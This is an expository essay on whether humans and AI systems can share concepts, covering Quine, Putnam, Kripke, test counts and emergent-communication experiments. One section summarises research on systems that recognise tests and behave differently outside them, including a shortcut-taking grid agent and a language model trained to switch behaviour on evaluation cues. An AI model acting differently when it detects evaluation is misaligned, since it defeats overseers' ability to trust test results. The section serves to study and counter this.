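Some systems might use concepts that no person has. Cappelen and Dever call the content of such concepts "alien content" and ask how people could communicate with a system that has it. They imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, traffic records and other data, and identifies a crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system as carriers of the same pattern. The factor might be a known disease, or it might fit none of our categories.

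Translation would then be impossible, because it pairs expressions with the same content. A follower of Davidson might object that an interpreter can always find some translation. Cappelen and Dever reply that an interpreter might recognise that the system is sorting things intelligently and still have no category that sorts them the same way. Davidson's method also relies on the speaker's beliefs and desires, which the system may not have.

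They suggest two ways of communicating without translation. One is bridging, which means finding a human content that corresponds to the alien one. The two contents might be similar, or one might be part of the other, as when a description captures part of what a painting represents. They might also play the same role. On one view, "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, so no statement translates it, but a listener who treats it as "I am in pain" will usually respond sensibly. To build a bridge to an AI system based on shared roles, people would need to know what role its contents play. Cappelen and Dever point out that existing accounts of such roles are modelled closely on human beings.

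The other way is integration, in which people acquire the alien content themselves. Officials could introduce the word "gloobish" and stipulate that it means "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". This is easy but achieves very little, because someone who can't read Greek could define a word in the same way to mean whatever a line of Greek means. The officials need "gloobish" to mean the feature itself. Burge's patient managed something like this with "arthritis" by relying on his doctors.

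Here people would have to defer to the system, and Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether they can. Deferring to someone may involve thinking that they know more about the subject, and it isn't obvious that the system knows anything. If its contents depend on causal contact with other users of its language, people could acquire them by interacting with it for a while. If they depend on conventions of trust and truthfulness, people might be unable to acquire them, because the system may be unable to take part in such conventions.

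Bridging by similarity belongs to the view that similar concepts suffice, and it requires someone to judge when the correspondence is close enough. If officials treat "gloobish" as roughly "infectious", they might help the hospital patients but still not know what to do about the high-pressure system. Integration doesn't really belong to this view, since people who succeeded at it would acquire the system's own concept.

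### How similar is similar enough?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that a claim that two things are similar is incomplete until one says in what respect. Kabbach and Herbelot raise a related worry about theories that require only similar concepts. If concepts that barely overlap count as similar, the requirement excludes almost nothing. It wouldn't even exclude a robot that takes "cup" to mean "white thing", since its concept and its owner's both apply to white cups.

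A defender can reply that two concepts are similar enough for a task if they allow the parties to complete it. But this is circular if success at the task is the only evidence of that similarity, because the similarity then can't explain the success.

Parikh's example avoids the circle. We can count the books that Ann and Bob agree about before anyone starts looking, and then calculate how much Ann's remark will help. "Similar enough to shorten the search" therefore has a definite meaning, but it applies only to that search. Suppose that Ann and Bob keep the same concepts and the same 40 books, and Ann makes other requests:

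| Ann's request | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Find my topology book, which is blue | Bob always finds it, after looking at 8.5 books on average |
| Bring me any blue book | If he picks at random from his blue pile, Ann agrees that the book is blue 75% of the time |
| Pack all my blue books | He packs 3 that she doesn't call blue and leaves behind 1 that she does |
| Count my blue books | He counts 12, and she would count 10 |

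Bob could find single books for Ann for years without a failure and would still pack the wrong ones the first time she asked him to pack books by colour. With a single book, he can use the title to check that he has the right one, whatever he thinks of its colour. When a task has an independent check like this, success is poor evidence about the concepts involved.

One could require the concepts to be similar enough for many tasks instead of one, but then they can differ less with each added task. For every book that Ann and Bob disagree about, the success of some request depends on that book, even if the request is only "Tell me whether this one is blue". Concepts similar enough for all such requests would have to be true of exactly the same books. The view was meant to avoid requiring this identity of content, so its defenders have to say which tasks count. They can do that for a machine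 that only sorts parcels, but nobody can list in advance everything an owner will ask of a household robot.

Counting disagreements doesn't provide a general measure either. Suppose a robot's concept of a nut matches its owner's except that it leaves out peanuts. The two concepts overlap more than Ann's and Bob's concepts of blue, and the robot might handle the word without trouble for a year. But if the owner then asks for a snack without nuts for a guest with a peanut allergy, the robot could serve peanuts.

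## Whether different concepts can pass the same tests

A robot whose concept of a nut leaves out peanuts may have passed every test its owner has tried, but it would fail if asked whether a peanut is a nut. Philosophers have also described pairs of meanings that no question could separate, because a speaker would say and do the same things in every possible situation, whichever one she meant. More testing reduces the owner's uncertainty about whether the robot counts peanuts as nuts, by an amount we can calculate, but it can't separate these pairs. Some philosophers doubt that there is even a fact about which of the two meanings the speaker has in mind.

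### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine describes a translator who meets a man speaking a completely unfamiliar language. A rabbit runs past and the man says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "rabbit". She has already worked out his words for yes and no, so she tests her guess by pointing to a rabbit of another colour and asking "Gavagai?", and he says yes. When she points to an owl, he says no.

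A second translator guesses that "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part", such as an ear still attached to a rabbit. He gets the same answers, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached parts of one. A third translator, who thinks the word refers to brief stages in a rabbit's life, also gets the same answers.

Quine argued that the translator could not settle the matter by asking whether one gavagai is the same as another. She could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would suggest that the word refers to the whole rabbit, because an ear and a foot are different parts. But she also has to translate the man's expression for "is the same as". If it means "is part of the same rabbit as", he will say yes even if "gavagai" refers to parts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gareth Evans and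 Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen objections based on this kind of question, while Christopher Hookway defended Quine on the grounds that one can always adjust the translation of the other words to fit.

Quine held that there is nothing more to meaning than how people are disposed to speak and respond, so if both translations fit all of those dispositions, neither is the correct one. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never singles out one theory of the physical world either, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine answered that translation has a further problem, because both translations would remain possible even if we knew every truth about nature. This answer assumes that only behaviour is relevant to meaning, so someone who thinks that the man's brain or the way he learned the word also matters doesn't have to accept it.

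In practice, translators choose "rabbit". According to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), Quine thought they follow a maxim that a short expression probably refers to something lasting and fairly uniform that moves as a whole against its background. They also assume that the speaker is enough like them to have a short word for rabbits, which is safer to assume about a person than about a robot.

*Concept Alignment* (2024) concludes from the gavagai example that people should judge mutual understanding with an AI system by whether they share a conceptual structure, not by how well the system uses language. But an argument by Hilary Putnam shows that a match in structure would still leave open what the structure refers to.

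### Shuffling three objects

Suppose a white cup stands on a white saucer, with a steel spoon beside them. We can reinterpret the words for these things by replacing each object with another: the saucer goes wherever the usual interpretation has the cup, the spoon wherever it has the saucer, and the cup wherever it has the spoon.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
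| "the cup" | the cup | the saucer |
| "the saucer" | the saucer | the spoon |
| "the spoon" | the spoon | the cup |
| "is white" | true of the cup and the saucer | true of the saucer and the spoon |
| "is on" | relates the cup to the saucer | relates the saucer to the spoon |

"The cup is white" is still true, because on the shuffled interpretation it is about the saucer, and the shuffled "is white" is true of the saucer. "The spoon is white" is still false, because it is now about the cup, and the shuffled "is white" isn't true of the cup. "The cup is on the saucer" is true on both interpretations, and "The saucer is on the cup" is false on both. These words can form 12 simple sentences, three with "is white" and nine with "is on", and each has the same truth value on both interpretations.

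This works for any number of objects. On the usual interpretation, "the cup" refers to an object *r*, "is white" is true of the objects in a set *S*, and "The cup is white" is true when *r* is in *S*. On the shuffled interpretation, the sentence is true when π(*r*) is in π(*S*), where π is the shuffle. Since π never maps two objects to the same one, the sentence is either true on both interpretations or false on both.

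The two interpretations also agree on which sentences are true when things change. The shuffled "is white" is true of the saucer exactly when the cup is white, so if someone paints the cup brown, "The cup is white" becomes false on both interpretations. We can treat "brought" in the same way. On the shuffled interpretation, "The robot brought the cup" is about the saucer, but the shuffled "brought" relates the robot to the saucer exactly when the robot has brought the cup. A robot with a perfect record on one interpretation therefore has a perfect record on the other. Examining the robot's internal structure wouldn't help us choose between them, because the shuffle changes nothing inside it.

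### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's example, which he developed in 1982 from Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules, is about arithmetic. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, quus:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

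If you meant quus, you should have answered 5. All your earlier sums fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what makes it true that you meant plus.

Saying that you learned a general rule for adding doesn't answer the sceptic, because you learned the rule in words, and the sceptic can reinterpret those too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes two problems with answering instead that you are disposed to give the sum whenever someone asks. First, some numbers are too large for anyone to add, so nobody has a disposition to add them. Second, people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and if her dispositions determined what she meant, she would be right.

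Kripke also considered whether a speaker might mean plus because she contains a machine that adds, much like the one an engineer might hope to find in a robot. He objected that a real machine is finite and can break down, and that nobody can tell when it has broken down without knowing what it was supposed to compute. An engineer who found that the robot adds digit by digit and carries in the usual way would still have excellent reason to expect it to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. Kripke was objecting to the claim that the mechanism makes 125 the *correct* answer.

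Unlike someone who meant undetached rabbit parts, someone who meant quus would be exposed by a single sum. But other versions of quus depart from plus only above a million, or only above a billion, and so on. For each version, there is a test that would exclude it, but no finite number of tests would exclude them all.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to language models. They report that models trained to add were nearly always right on sums of the lengths they had trained on, but that their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research improved performance on longer sums, some considerably, but didn't prevent the collapse.

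Barman and colleagues think the plus and quus problem predicts this result. The result is good evidence that success on sums of familiar lengths is a poor guide to performance on longer ones, but Kripke's argument doesn't predict mistakes. His sceptic would ask what makes it true that a model means plus rather than quus even if the model had never made a mistake. These models did make mistakes, which the researchers found through ordinary testing with longer sums.

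### Causal contact and naturalness

One reply to Putnam is that words refer to the things that cause people to use them. When the robot reports that the cup is on the table, light from the cup has reached its camera and helped cause the report. The saucer doesn't play that role, so "the cup" doesn't refer to the saucer.

Putnam answered that this causal proposal only adds sentences to our theory of the world, and that we can reinterpret the word "cause" along with all the others. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that this misunderstands the proposal, which is that words refer to whatever actually stands in the right causal relation to them, and not merely that sentences about causes must be true. Lewis accepted that a sceptic who questions every word of every reply can't lose the debate, but thought the reply could still be correct.

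Causal contact is less helpful against Quine's argument. Light that reaches a camera from a rabbit also reaches it from the rabbit's ear and from the present stage of the rabbit's life, so causal contact gives no reason to prefer any of the three translations.

Lewis preferred an answer based on naturalness. Most ways of grouping things are arbitrary, and he proposed that words tend to refer to groups whose members really are alike. Some groups are more natural than others. The silver things form a more natural group than the metal things, and the green things a less natural one than either. The "grue" things, which in one version of Nelson Goodman's example are green up to a certain time and blue afterwards, are less natural still. On this view, other things being equal, the best interpretation is the one that assigns the most natural referents, so "rabbit" refers to rabbits and not to their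 undetached parts. Lewis said much the same about quus, because adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get large, and quadding does not.

One objection to relying on naturalness is that it isn't obvious that one kind of naturalness could apply both to rabbits and to mathematical functions. People also know what they mean by "plus" without working out which function is most natural. And there may not always be a single most natural candidate. For example, a concept of a cup that includes espresso cups seems about as natural as one that doesn't. But an owner can find out which of these concepts her robot has by showing it an espresso cup, so naturalness is needed mainly where tests can't tell the candidates apart.

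Kripke's own solution is that we say someone means plus if her answers agree often enough with those of her community and her mistakes aren't bizarre. Barman and colleagues point out that this standard doesn't apply equally to people and models. Other speakers keep correcting a person, whereas a model is tested against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements about particular cases.

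All three arguments apply to people as much as to machines. If the owner can't rule out that her robot means "undetached cup part", she can't rule it out for her neighbour either, so these arguments give her no special reason to distrust the robot. If causal contact and naturalness determine what her neighbour's word "cup" refers to, they could do the same for a robot that sees and handles cups. Quine thought the indeterminacy extended even to one's own words, but critics find this very hard to believe because people seem to know what they mean.

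### How many tests it takes

Psychologists often cite Quine for the claim that a child who hears a new word faces infinitely many possible meanings and so couldn't learn it without strong built-in assumptions. In *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014) think that Quine was more concerned with different meanings that always apply to the same things. They show mathematically that infinitely many candidate meanings needn't prevent learning.

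In one model, an ideal learner considers a set of plausible meanings each time she hears a word, and keeps only those she has considered every time. In the simplest version, she always considers the right meaning, and each wrong meaning has some chance of being left out each time.

Suppose she considers the first wrong meaning half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth of the time, and so on without end. If these events are independent from one occasion to the next, the probability that any wrong meaning survives *t* occasions is at most

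1/2^*t* + 1/4^*t* + 1/8^*t* + … = 1/(2^*t* − 1).

After five occasions, this is 1/31, or about 3%. The wrong meanings become implausible very quickly in this example, but Blythe and colleagues show that a much weaker ranking can be enough for learning to finish in a finite time, though that time could be far longer than a childhood.

The robot's owner can also eliminate rival meanings. Suppose that the robot's concept of a cup differs from hers in 2% of everyday cases. If each exchange involves a randomly chosen case and every difference shows, the probability that 100 exchanges all succeed is

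0.98^100 ≈ 13%.

But some differences won't show. If the robot counts the sugar bowl as a cup, it may still happen to pick up a real cup when she asks for one. If only a quarter of the differing cases expose the difference, the chance of failure in each exchange falls to 0.5%, and the probability of 100 successes is

0.995^100 ≈ 61%.

Even after a year of daily requests it is about 16%.

These figures give the probability of a perfect record if the concepts differ, but the owner wants to know the probability that they differ given a perfect record. That also depends on how likely she thought a difference was beforehand. If she thought an exact match and this particular difference were equally likely, then after 100 successes the probability that the concepts differ is 0.61/(1 + 0.61), or about 38%.

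She might settle for ruling out large differences. If the robot's concept differs from hers in at least 1% of cases and every difference shows, the probability that it passes 299 random tests is just under 5%. This assumes that the robot already had its concept when the tests began. If it learned the word from the same exchanges, it will have ended up with some concept that fits them, so the fact that it passes is less impressive. The owner then needs enough tests to make it unlikely that *any* bad concept would fit. A standard result in learning theory says how many are enough:

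*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

Here *m* is the number of tests, |*H*| is the number of concepts the robot could have learned, ε is the share of cases in which she is willing to let it differ from her, and δ is the risk she accepts that a worse concept passes. The reasoning is short:

1. A concept that differs from hers in more than a share ε of cases passes one random test with probability less than 1 − ε.
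2. It passes *m* independent tests with probability less than (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most *e*^(−ε*m*).
3. There are at most |*H*| such concepts, so the probability that at least one of them passes is less than |*H*| × *e*^(−ε*m*).
4. Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

Suppose there are 20 kinds of doubtful vessel, such as espresso cups, paper cups and sugar bowls, and that a concept of a cup can include or exclude each kind. That makes 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible concepts. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the owner needs

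*m* ≥ 100 × (13.86 + 3.00) ≈ 1,690 tests.

Doubling the number of possible concepts adds only about 69 tests, but ten times as many tests are needed if rival concepts can differ in as few as 0.1% of cases rather than 1%. No number of tests can rule out a rival that never gives a different answer, as in Quine's and Putnam's examples.

The result holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose espresso cups make up 1% of the cases in the owner's kitchen, and the robot's concept differs from hers only by excluding them. The robot meets her standard at home, but if she lends it to a café where half the cups are espresso cups, it will be wrong about half the cups. The tests must also be independent, unlike a year of requests for the same white cup.

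### Choosing the tests

The owner can use far fewer tests if she chooses them deliberately. If she knows what the 20 kinds of doubtful vessel are, she can show the robot one of each and ask whether it is a cup. Each answer halves the number of remaining concepts, so 20 tests replace about 1,690, provided the robot answers consistently.

A single well-designed test can also exclude several rivals at once. Suppose she suspects that the robot takes "cup" to mean "white thing", "glazed thing", "thing with a handle" or "whatever I last touched". She puts a brown paper cup without a handle next to a white glazed jug with a handle, touches the jug, and asks for the cup. Under all four rivals, the robot should bring the jug. If it brings the paper cup, she can reject all four, unless the robot slipped. If it brings the jug, she needs further tests to find out which rival is right.

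*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) relates Quine's problem to a vision system for which "wolf" means snow. The system does well as long as the wolves in its pictures stand in snow and the dogs don't, but a wolf on grass or a husky in snow would reveal the mistake.

Barman and colleagues designed a similar test for arithmetic. They took 214 school problems and paired each with a variant that had the same structure but a different story and different numbers. They asked models to write down the general formula behind a problem and apply it to the variant's numbers. The test can show whether a model that solves the original problem can also state the rule and use it elsewhere.

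Discriminating tests exclude only the rival concepts that someone has thought of, and any others that happen to fail the same tests. For example, an owner who has never considered glaze has no reason to buy a paper cup. Random tests can expose a difference that nobody suspected, so it makes sense to use both kinds.

### When a system can tell that it is being tested

All these calculations assume that the robot behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what happens without this assumption. The paper is about whether an AI system follows the aims and rules people intend, but the same reasoning applies to its concepts.

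Santos-Grueiro proves that if two hypotheses about a system predict the same behaviour throughout a finite test but different behaviour elsewhere, no result of that test can show which is true. This follows almost immediately from the assumptions, one of which is that such a pair of hypotheses exists. In practice, the result means that repeating the same kind of test doesn't help. With ordinary random testing, each success makes a large difference between behaviour in the test and elsewhere less likely, but a system that recognises the test can succeed every time and still behave differently elsewhere.

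In a simulation, agents had to cross a grid containing deadly lava. The 1,000 test layouts always had visible guardrails, while outside the test the guardrails were there only half the time. One agent always avoided the lava. Another took a risky shortcut whenever there were few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs each, they failed at these rates:

| Agent | Failures in the test layouts | Failures outside the test |
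| --- | --- | --- |
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut when guardrails are few | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The second agent did slightly better in the test. It didn't need to know what a test was, because the guardrails were enough of a cue.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama 3.2, to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced ordinary use. It gave the right label every time on prompts it hadn't seen before. When the announcements were reworded, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and neither label in about two thirds. Ordinary training can therefore produce a system that switches its behaviour in response to an announcement. But a few rephrased instructions were enough to reveal that this switch depended heavily on particular wording.

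One remedy is to make tests resemble ordinary life. Let *V* be the largest difference between the probability of any behaviour in a test and its probability outside one, and let *I* be the amount of information that the system's surroundings give it about which situation it is in. If both situations are equally likely, Santos-Grueiro shows that

*V* ≤ √(2*I*).

Measured with natural logarithms, *I* is zero if the surroundings contain no clue and about 0.69 if they give the test away completely. If *I* is 0.02, the probability of any behaviour can differ by at most 20 percentage points between a test and ordinary use. If it is zero, the system must behave the same way in both. The owner could therefore learn more by leaving a paper cup on the counter on an ordinary morning than by setting out a row of vessels and watching.

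Santos-Grueiro suggests combining behavioural tests with evidence about a system's internal structure, but acknowledges that it is hard to show what an internal feature represents. For example, an engineer could look for a state in the robot that responds to signs of a test, then intervene on it.

Even if the robot behaves differently when nobody is testing it, the owner can't conclude that its concept of a cup differs from hers. It might bring her a bowl on ordinary mornings because the bowls are nearer, even though it represents bowls and cups as different things. She would have to find out whether it still distinguishes cups from bowls when it brings her a bowl.

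## What experiments with artificial agents found

Researchers can see how small artificial agents that invent their own signals use and interpret each one, so they can compare the agents more directly than a person can compare her concept of a cup with a robot's. They have found that two agents can communicate successfully every time while using the signals in opposite ways, and that adding a third agent usually prevents this.

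### Two agents in separate rooms

*Successful Misunderstandings* used a version of Lewis's signalling game in which the agents share almost nothing but the signals. Two agents are in separate rooms. In each round, one sees a red or green light and sends a signal. The other can't see the light but has to open or close a switch. For each colour, one action gives both agents a reward of 1 and the other gives both a penalty of 1. The agents don't know which action goes with which colour, and the sender never finds out what the receiver did. Each agent plays both roles.

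The agents learn by keeping totals. An agent that sends a signal adds the reward to its total for that signal and the colour it saw. An agent that receives a signal adds the reward to a separate total for that signal and the action it took. Both then favour whatever has the highest total, with some random experimentation in the first 5,000 rounds. After 10,000 rounds the researchers changed who could interact with whom, and then ran another 10,000. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times, with these average results at the end of each phase:

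| Group | Reward, first phase | Alignment, first phase | Reward, second phase | Alignment, second phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two agents, then a third joins | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Three agents who all interact, then a fourth joins | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Three agents, two of whom interact only in the second phase | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Alignment measures how similarly the agents use the signals, and is 1 if they use them identically. Rewards range from −1 to 1, so an average of 0.80 means that 90% of rounds succeeded.

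The alignment of 0.48 is an average over very different outcomes. In about 40% of the repetitions, the two agents interpreted the signals in the same way nearly all the time, and in another 40% they almost never did. Suppose the right actions are to open the switch when the light is red and to close it when the light is green. A successful misunderstanding then looks like this, with "ba" and "du" as the signals:

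| Agent | Sends for red | Sends for green | On receiving "ba" | On receiving "du" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | "ba" | "du" | closes the switch | opens the switch |
| B | "du" | "ba" | opens the switch | closes the switch |

A and B succeed in every round, whichever of them is the sender. But A sends "ba" for red and responds to "ba" with the right action for green, so it would fail every time with a copy of itself. If A assumed that B also sends "ba" for red, it would wrongly conclude that a red light calls for closing the switch, because it earns a reward whenever it closes the switch on receiving "ba".

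More rounds between A and B can't reveal the mismatch. There are only four kinds of round, since either agent can be the sender and the light can be either colour, and the agents succeed in all four.

### Why a third agent makes a difference

Assume each agent has exactly one signal for each colour and responds to a signal the same way whoever sends it. Let *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) be the signals A and B send for colour *x*, let *r* be the third agent C's response to a signal, and let *f*(*x*) be the right action.

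1. If C always succeeds as a receiver with A, then *r*(*a*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for both colours.
2. If C always succeeds with B as well, then *r*(*b*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*).
3. Red and green call for different actions, so only one of the two signals can make C open the switch. A and B must both send that signal for red, and both must send the other one for green.
4. When A is the receiver for B and C, the same reasoning shows that B and C send the same signals. So all three agents do.
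5. C responds correctly to A's signals, and its own signals are the same as A's, so it would also respond correctly to a copy of itself.

With only two agents, A's responses constrain what B sends, and B's responses constrain what A sends, but nothing connects what A sends with what B sends. Each agent can settle on either of two codes, so four arrangements always succeed, and the agents' codes match in two of them. If all four are equally likely, average alignment should be 0.5, close to the 0.48 the researchers found. With three colours and three actions, each agent would have six possible codes, and the chance of a complete match would fall to one in six. In a game of that size, and in another with unequal rewards, the researchers again found that three agents who all interacted developed shared interpretations.

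The same reasoning accounts for the third group in the table. Suppose A and B interact only with C. C's responses force A and B to send the same signals, but C's signals match theirs only half the time. The average match over the three pairs should therefore be (1 + ½ + ½)/3, or about 0.67, and the measured value was 0.68. When A and B meet in the second phase, they should fail every time in the half of the repetitions where C's code differs from theirs. The average reward would be 1/3 in those repetitions and 0.67 over all repetitions. The measured average was 0.69 in the first 100 rounds and had barely risen 10,000 rounds later.

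That failure to recover probably has more to do with how these agents learn than with misunderstandings in general. The agents had stopped experimenting long before the second phase, and a few failures could hardly change totals built up over thousands of rounds. People can talk about a misunderstanding once they discover it.

The researchers conclude that shared interpretations require at least three agents who all interact with each other. But the derivation requires only that chains of contact link everyone and that the group can't be split into two camps whose members interact only with the other camp. Five agents in a ring would meet this condition. When the researchers tested four agents split into two such camps, about half of the repetitions ended in successful misunderstandings.

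The result also depends on the robot using the same meanings with everyone. A robot that recognised voices could learn one set of meanings for its owner and another for her neighbour, and could then succeed with both even if the two women's meanings differed.

### Whether the separate rooms matter

The separate rooms prevent the agents from noticing a mismatch. If A could watch B, it would see B open the switch when the light was red, and could work out that it should do the same when it receives its own signal for red. Knowing the rewards would also help. If A closed the switch on "ba" and earned a reward, it could infer that the light in B's room had been green, although A sends "ba" for red. People and household robots share a kitchen, so one might expect them to avoid this misunderstanding.

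But agents that share an environment don't always use messages in the same way. In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019) gave two agents different halves of the same picture and had them exchange messages before choosing one of ten captions. Pairs that had trained together did well, but when an agent played with a copy of itself, its success rate fell to 10%, the same as guessing. In groups of three to ten agents, an agent did as well with a copy of itself as with another member of the group.

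Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, made the agents' situations as symmetrical as they could. One agent saw a fruit and the other saw two tools, and they exchanged messages until one of them chose a tool for the fruit. Either agent could get the fruit, and either could start. Pairs chose the better tool 97.4% of the time, but an agent playing with a copy of itself did so only 67% of the time. When Bouchacourt and Baroni trained a program to read the messages and then swapped the agents' roles, the program did no better than a guess based on how common each object was. The agents could still reach 67% without even a partly shared code because some tools are useful for most fruit.

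In Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, the agents moved around the same small grid. Each could see the value of only one of two items, and both had to pick up the more valuable one at the same moment. These are the success rates:

| Training | With another agent | With a copy of itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two agents | 98.7% | 6.5% |
| Two agents, sometimes playing with copies of themselves | 96.8% | 96.8% |
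| Three agents | 97.7% | 94.4% |

In all these experiments, the agents learn to send signals and to interpret them as two separate skills, and with only two agents, nothing rewards them for making the skills agree. This causes the problem, not the separate rooms. Having an agent practice with a copy of itself rewards agreement directly, and adding a third agent rewards it indirectly.

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also trained 15 agents in a ring, each playing only with its two neighbours. Some agents' messages were more like those of an agent they had never played with than those of their own partners. The derivation suggests why, since agents two places apart share a receiver. If it applied exactly, all 15 would have ended up with the same code, because moving around an odd-numbered ring two places at a time reaches everyone. But real agents sometimes fail, and can learn to respond to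 several signals the same way, so small differences can add up. Even when the agents also practised with copies of themselves, success declined with distance around the ring, much as mutual understanding does along the chain of villages from Assam to Afghanistan.

Unlike two agents who start from nothing, a robot's owner already understands words the way she uses them. If the robot always succeeds when it speaks to her, it must be using the words she would have used, since she responds correctly only to those. If it always succeeds when she speaks, it must respond as she would. Swapped meanings like A's and B's therefore can't last between the robot and its owner, at least for the cases that have come up.

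### Agreeing on something people don't see

Agents can also interpret signals the same way as each other but differently from people. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied a reference game with photographs of 463 kinds of thing, such as beavers and bayonets. Both agents saw the same two photographs, which always showed different kinds of thing. The sender knew which was the target and sent one of 100 symbols, and the receiver chose a photograph. The agents received each photograph as a list of numbers from a network that had already learned to recognise objects, rather than as raw pixels. It would therefore seem easiest for them to keep that network's groupings and name the objects.

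The agents succeeded in 96 of 100 training runs. Bouchacourt and Baroni then compared similarity structures, using the rank correlation described earlier. The two agents' structures correlated with each other at 0.98, but with the original network's at only 0.33. Two photographs of avocados were very similar for the original network (0.82) but far apart for the sender (−0.27). A telephone and a cabin in a field were unrelated for the original network (0.02) but almost the same for the sender (0.94).

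The researchers then replaced the photographs with random numbers, so the inputs no longer showed any objects. The agents still picked the right item 95% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In over 99% of these pairs, the sender's preferred symbol changed when the other item became the target. The agents were apparently comparing the two items on some low-level property, much as a person might say "the darker one" about two smudges without knowing what either was.

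One remedy is to show the agents different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, so that they can't rely on details of one picture. With this change, only 19 of 100 runs succeeded. In those runs, the agents' structures correlated with each other at 0.90 and with the original network's at about 0.4. The agents also still did well on random numbers.

These results show a problem with judging shared concepts by comparing two systems' internal structures. The agents' structures matched each other almost perfectly, but the match was based on something other than categories such as beavers and bayonets. Only a comparison with a third structure, closer to the way people group things, revealed this.

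### Translating the agents' messages

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) translated messages that artificial agents had invented. The messages were lists of numbers, which they called "neuralese". They had no bilingual speakers or matched texts to learn from, so they defined two messages as having the same meaning if both lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

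Let *x* be the speaker's situation, *y* what the listener can already see, and *z* the message. The belief that the message should produce is

*p*(*x* | *z*, *y*) = *p*(*z* | *x*) *p*(*x*, *y*) / Σ *p*(*z* | *x*′) *p*(*x*′, *y*),

where the sum runs over all the situations *x*′ the speaker might be in. Suppose a self-driving car sends a certain message in 80% of the situations where it is entering a crossing and in 20% of those where it isn't, and both are equally likely beforehand. Another car that receives the message should then be 80% confident that the first one is entering the crossing. To translate the message, Andreas and colleagues look for the human phrase that would produce the most similar belief, averaged over the contexts in which people and agents use the two expressions.

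They give an example to show why they didn't define meaning by what the listener does. One language has a name for every shape, but another has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull one lever if the shape is large and another if it is small. There are three shapes. One is large and has few sides. The other two, a large hexagon and a small shape, have many. If a translator renders "hexagon" as "many", the listener has a true belief about the shape but may pull the wrong lever. If the translator says "few", the listener will pull the right lever but have a false belief, so a translator who cared only about the listener's actions would have to mistranslate.

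Closely matched beliefs limit how much reward a listener can lose through translation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average difference between the beliefs, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most *D*, then translation lowers a rational listener's expected reward by at most √(2*D*), or 0.2 when *D* = 0.02. But a small loss of reward does not guarantee that the beliefs are similar, as the listener with the false belief about the hexagon shows.

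Completing a task together can reveal little about whether agents and people understand each other's messages, as a driving game illustrates. Two cars that couldn't see each other had to reach their destinations without colliding. A car controlled by an agent and a car replaying a person's recorded moves completed the task 67% of the time when messages were translated by matching beliefs, and 64% of the time when translations were picked at random. The recorded car couldn't react, which probably made the messages matter less than they would in real traffic. Andreas and colleagues also tested understanding directly, by asking which of two situations a message had come from. With belief matching, answers were correct 57% of the time for the agents' messages and 61% for people's, compared with 50% for random translations.

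A poor translation doesn't prove that a message had no human meaning. In *Neural Babel*, a small UniReps project, two networks had to communicate rules for selecting objects, such as "blue" or "red and circle". They succeeded 99.56% of the time, but a third network, used to translate their messages into words, recovered the exact rule in only 38% of cases. About 39% of its translations weren't proper rules. Among those that were, 71% selected the right objects, so much of the failure came from the translator.

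### When agents learn human-like categories

According to *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data*, the codes that trained agents invent still often differ from human language in length and in how they combine parts. But some experiments have produced categories much like people's by changing what the agents had to distinguish or what they were rewarded for.

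Bernard, Mickus and Takamura (2024), in *The Emergence of High-Level Semantics in a Signaling Game*, varied the pictures the receiver had to choose between. Each picture showed a cube or a sphere that was large or small, red or blue, and in one of four positions, which makes 32 categories. They measured how well the receiver could use a message to pick out a *different* picture of the same category, where guessing scores 0.5. They also measured abstractness, which is close to 1 if the message doesn't help the receiver tell the sender's picture from another of the same category.

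| The receiver chooses between | Category score | Abstractness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another picture of the sender's category and one of a different category | 0.986 | 0.992 |
| The sender's picture and one of a different category | 0.992 | 0.853 |
| The sender's picture and any other picture | 0.771 | 0.511 |

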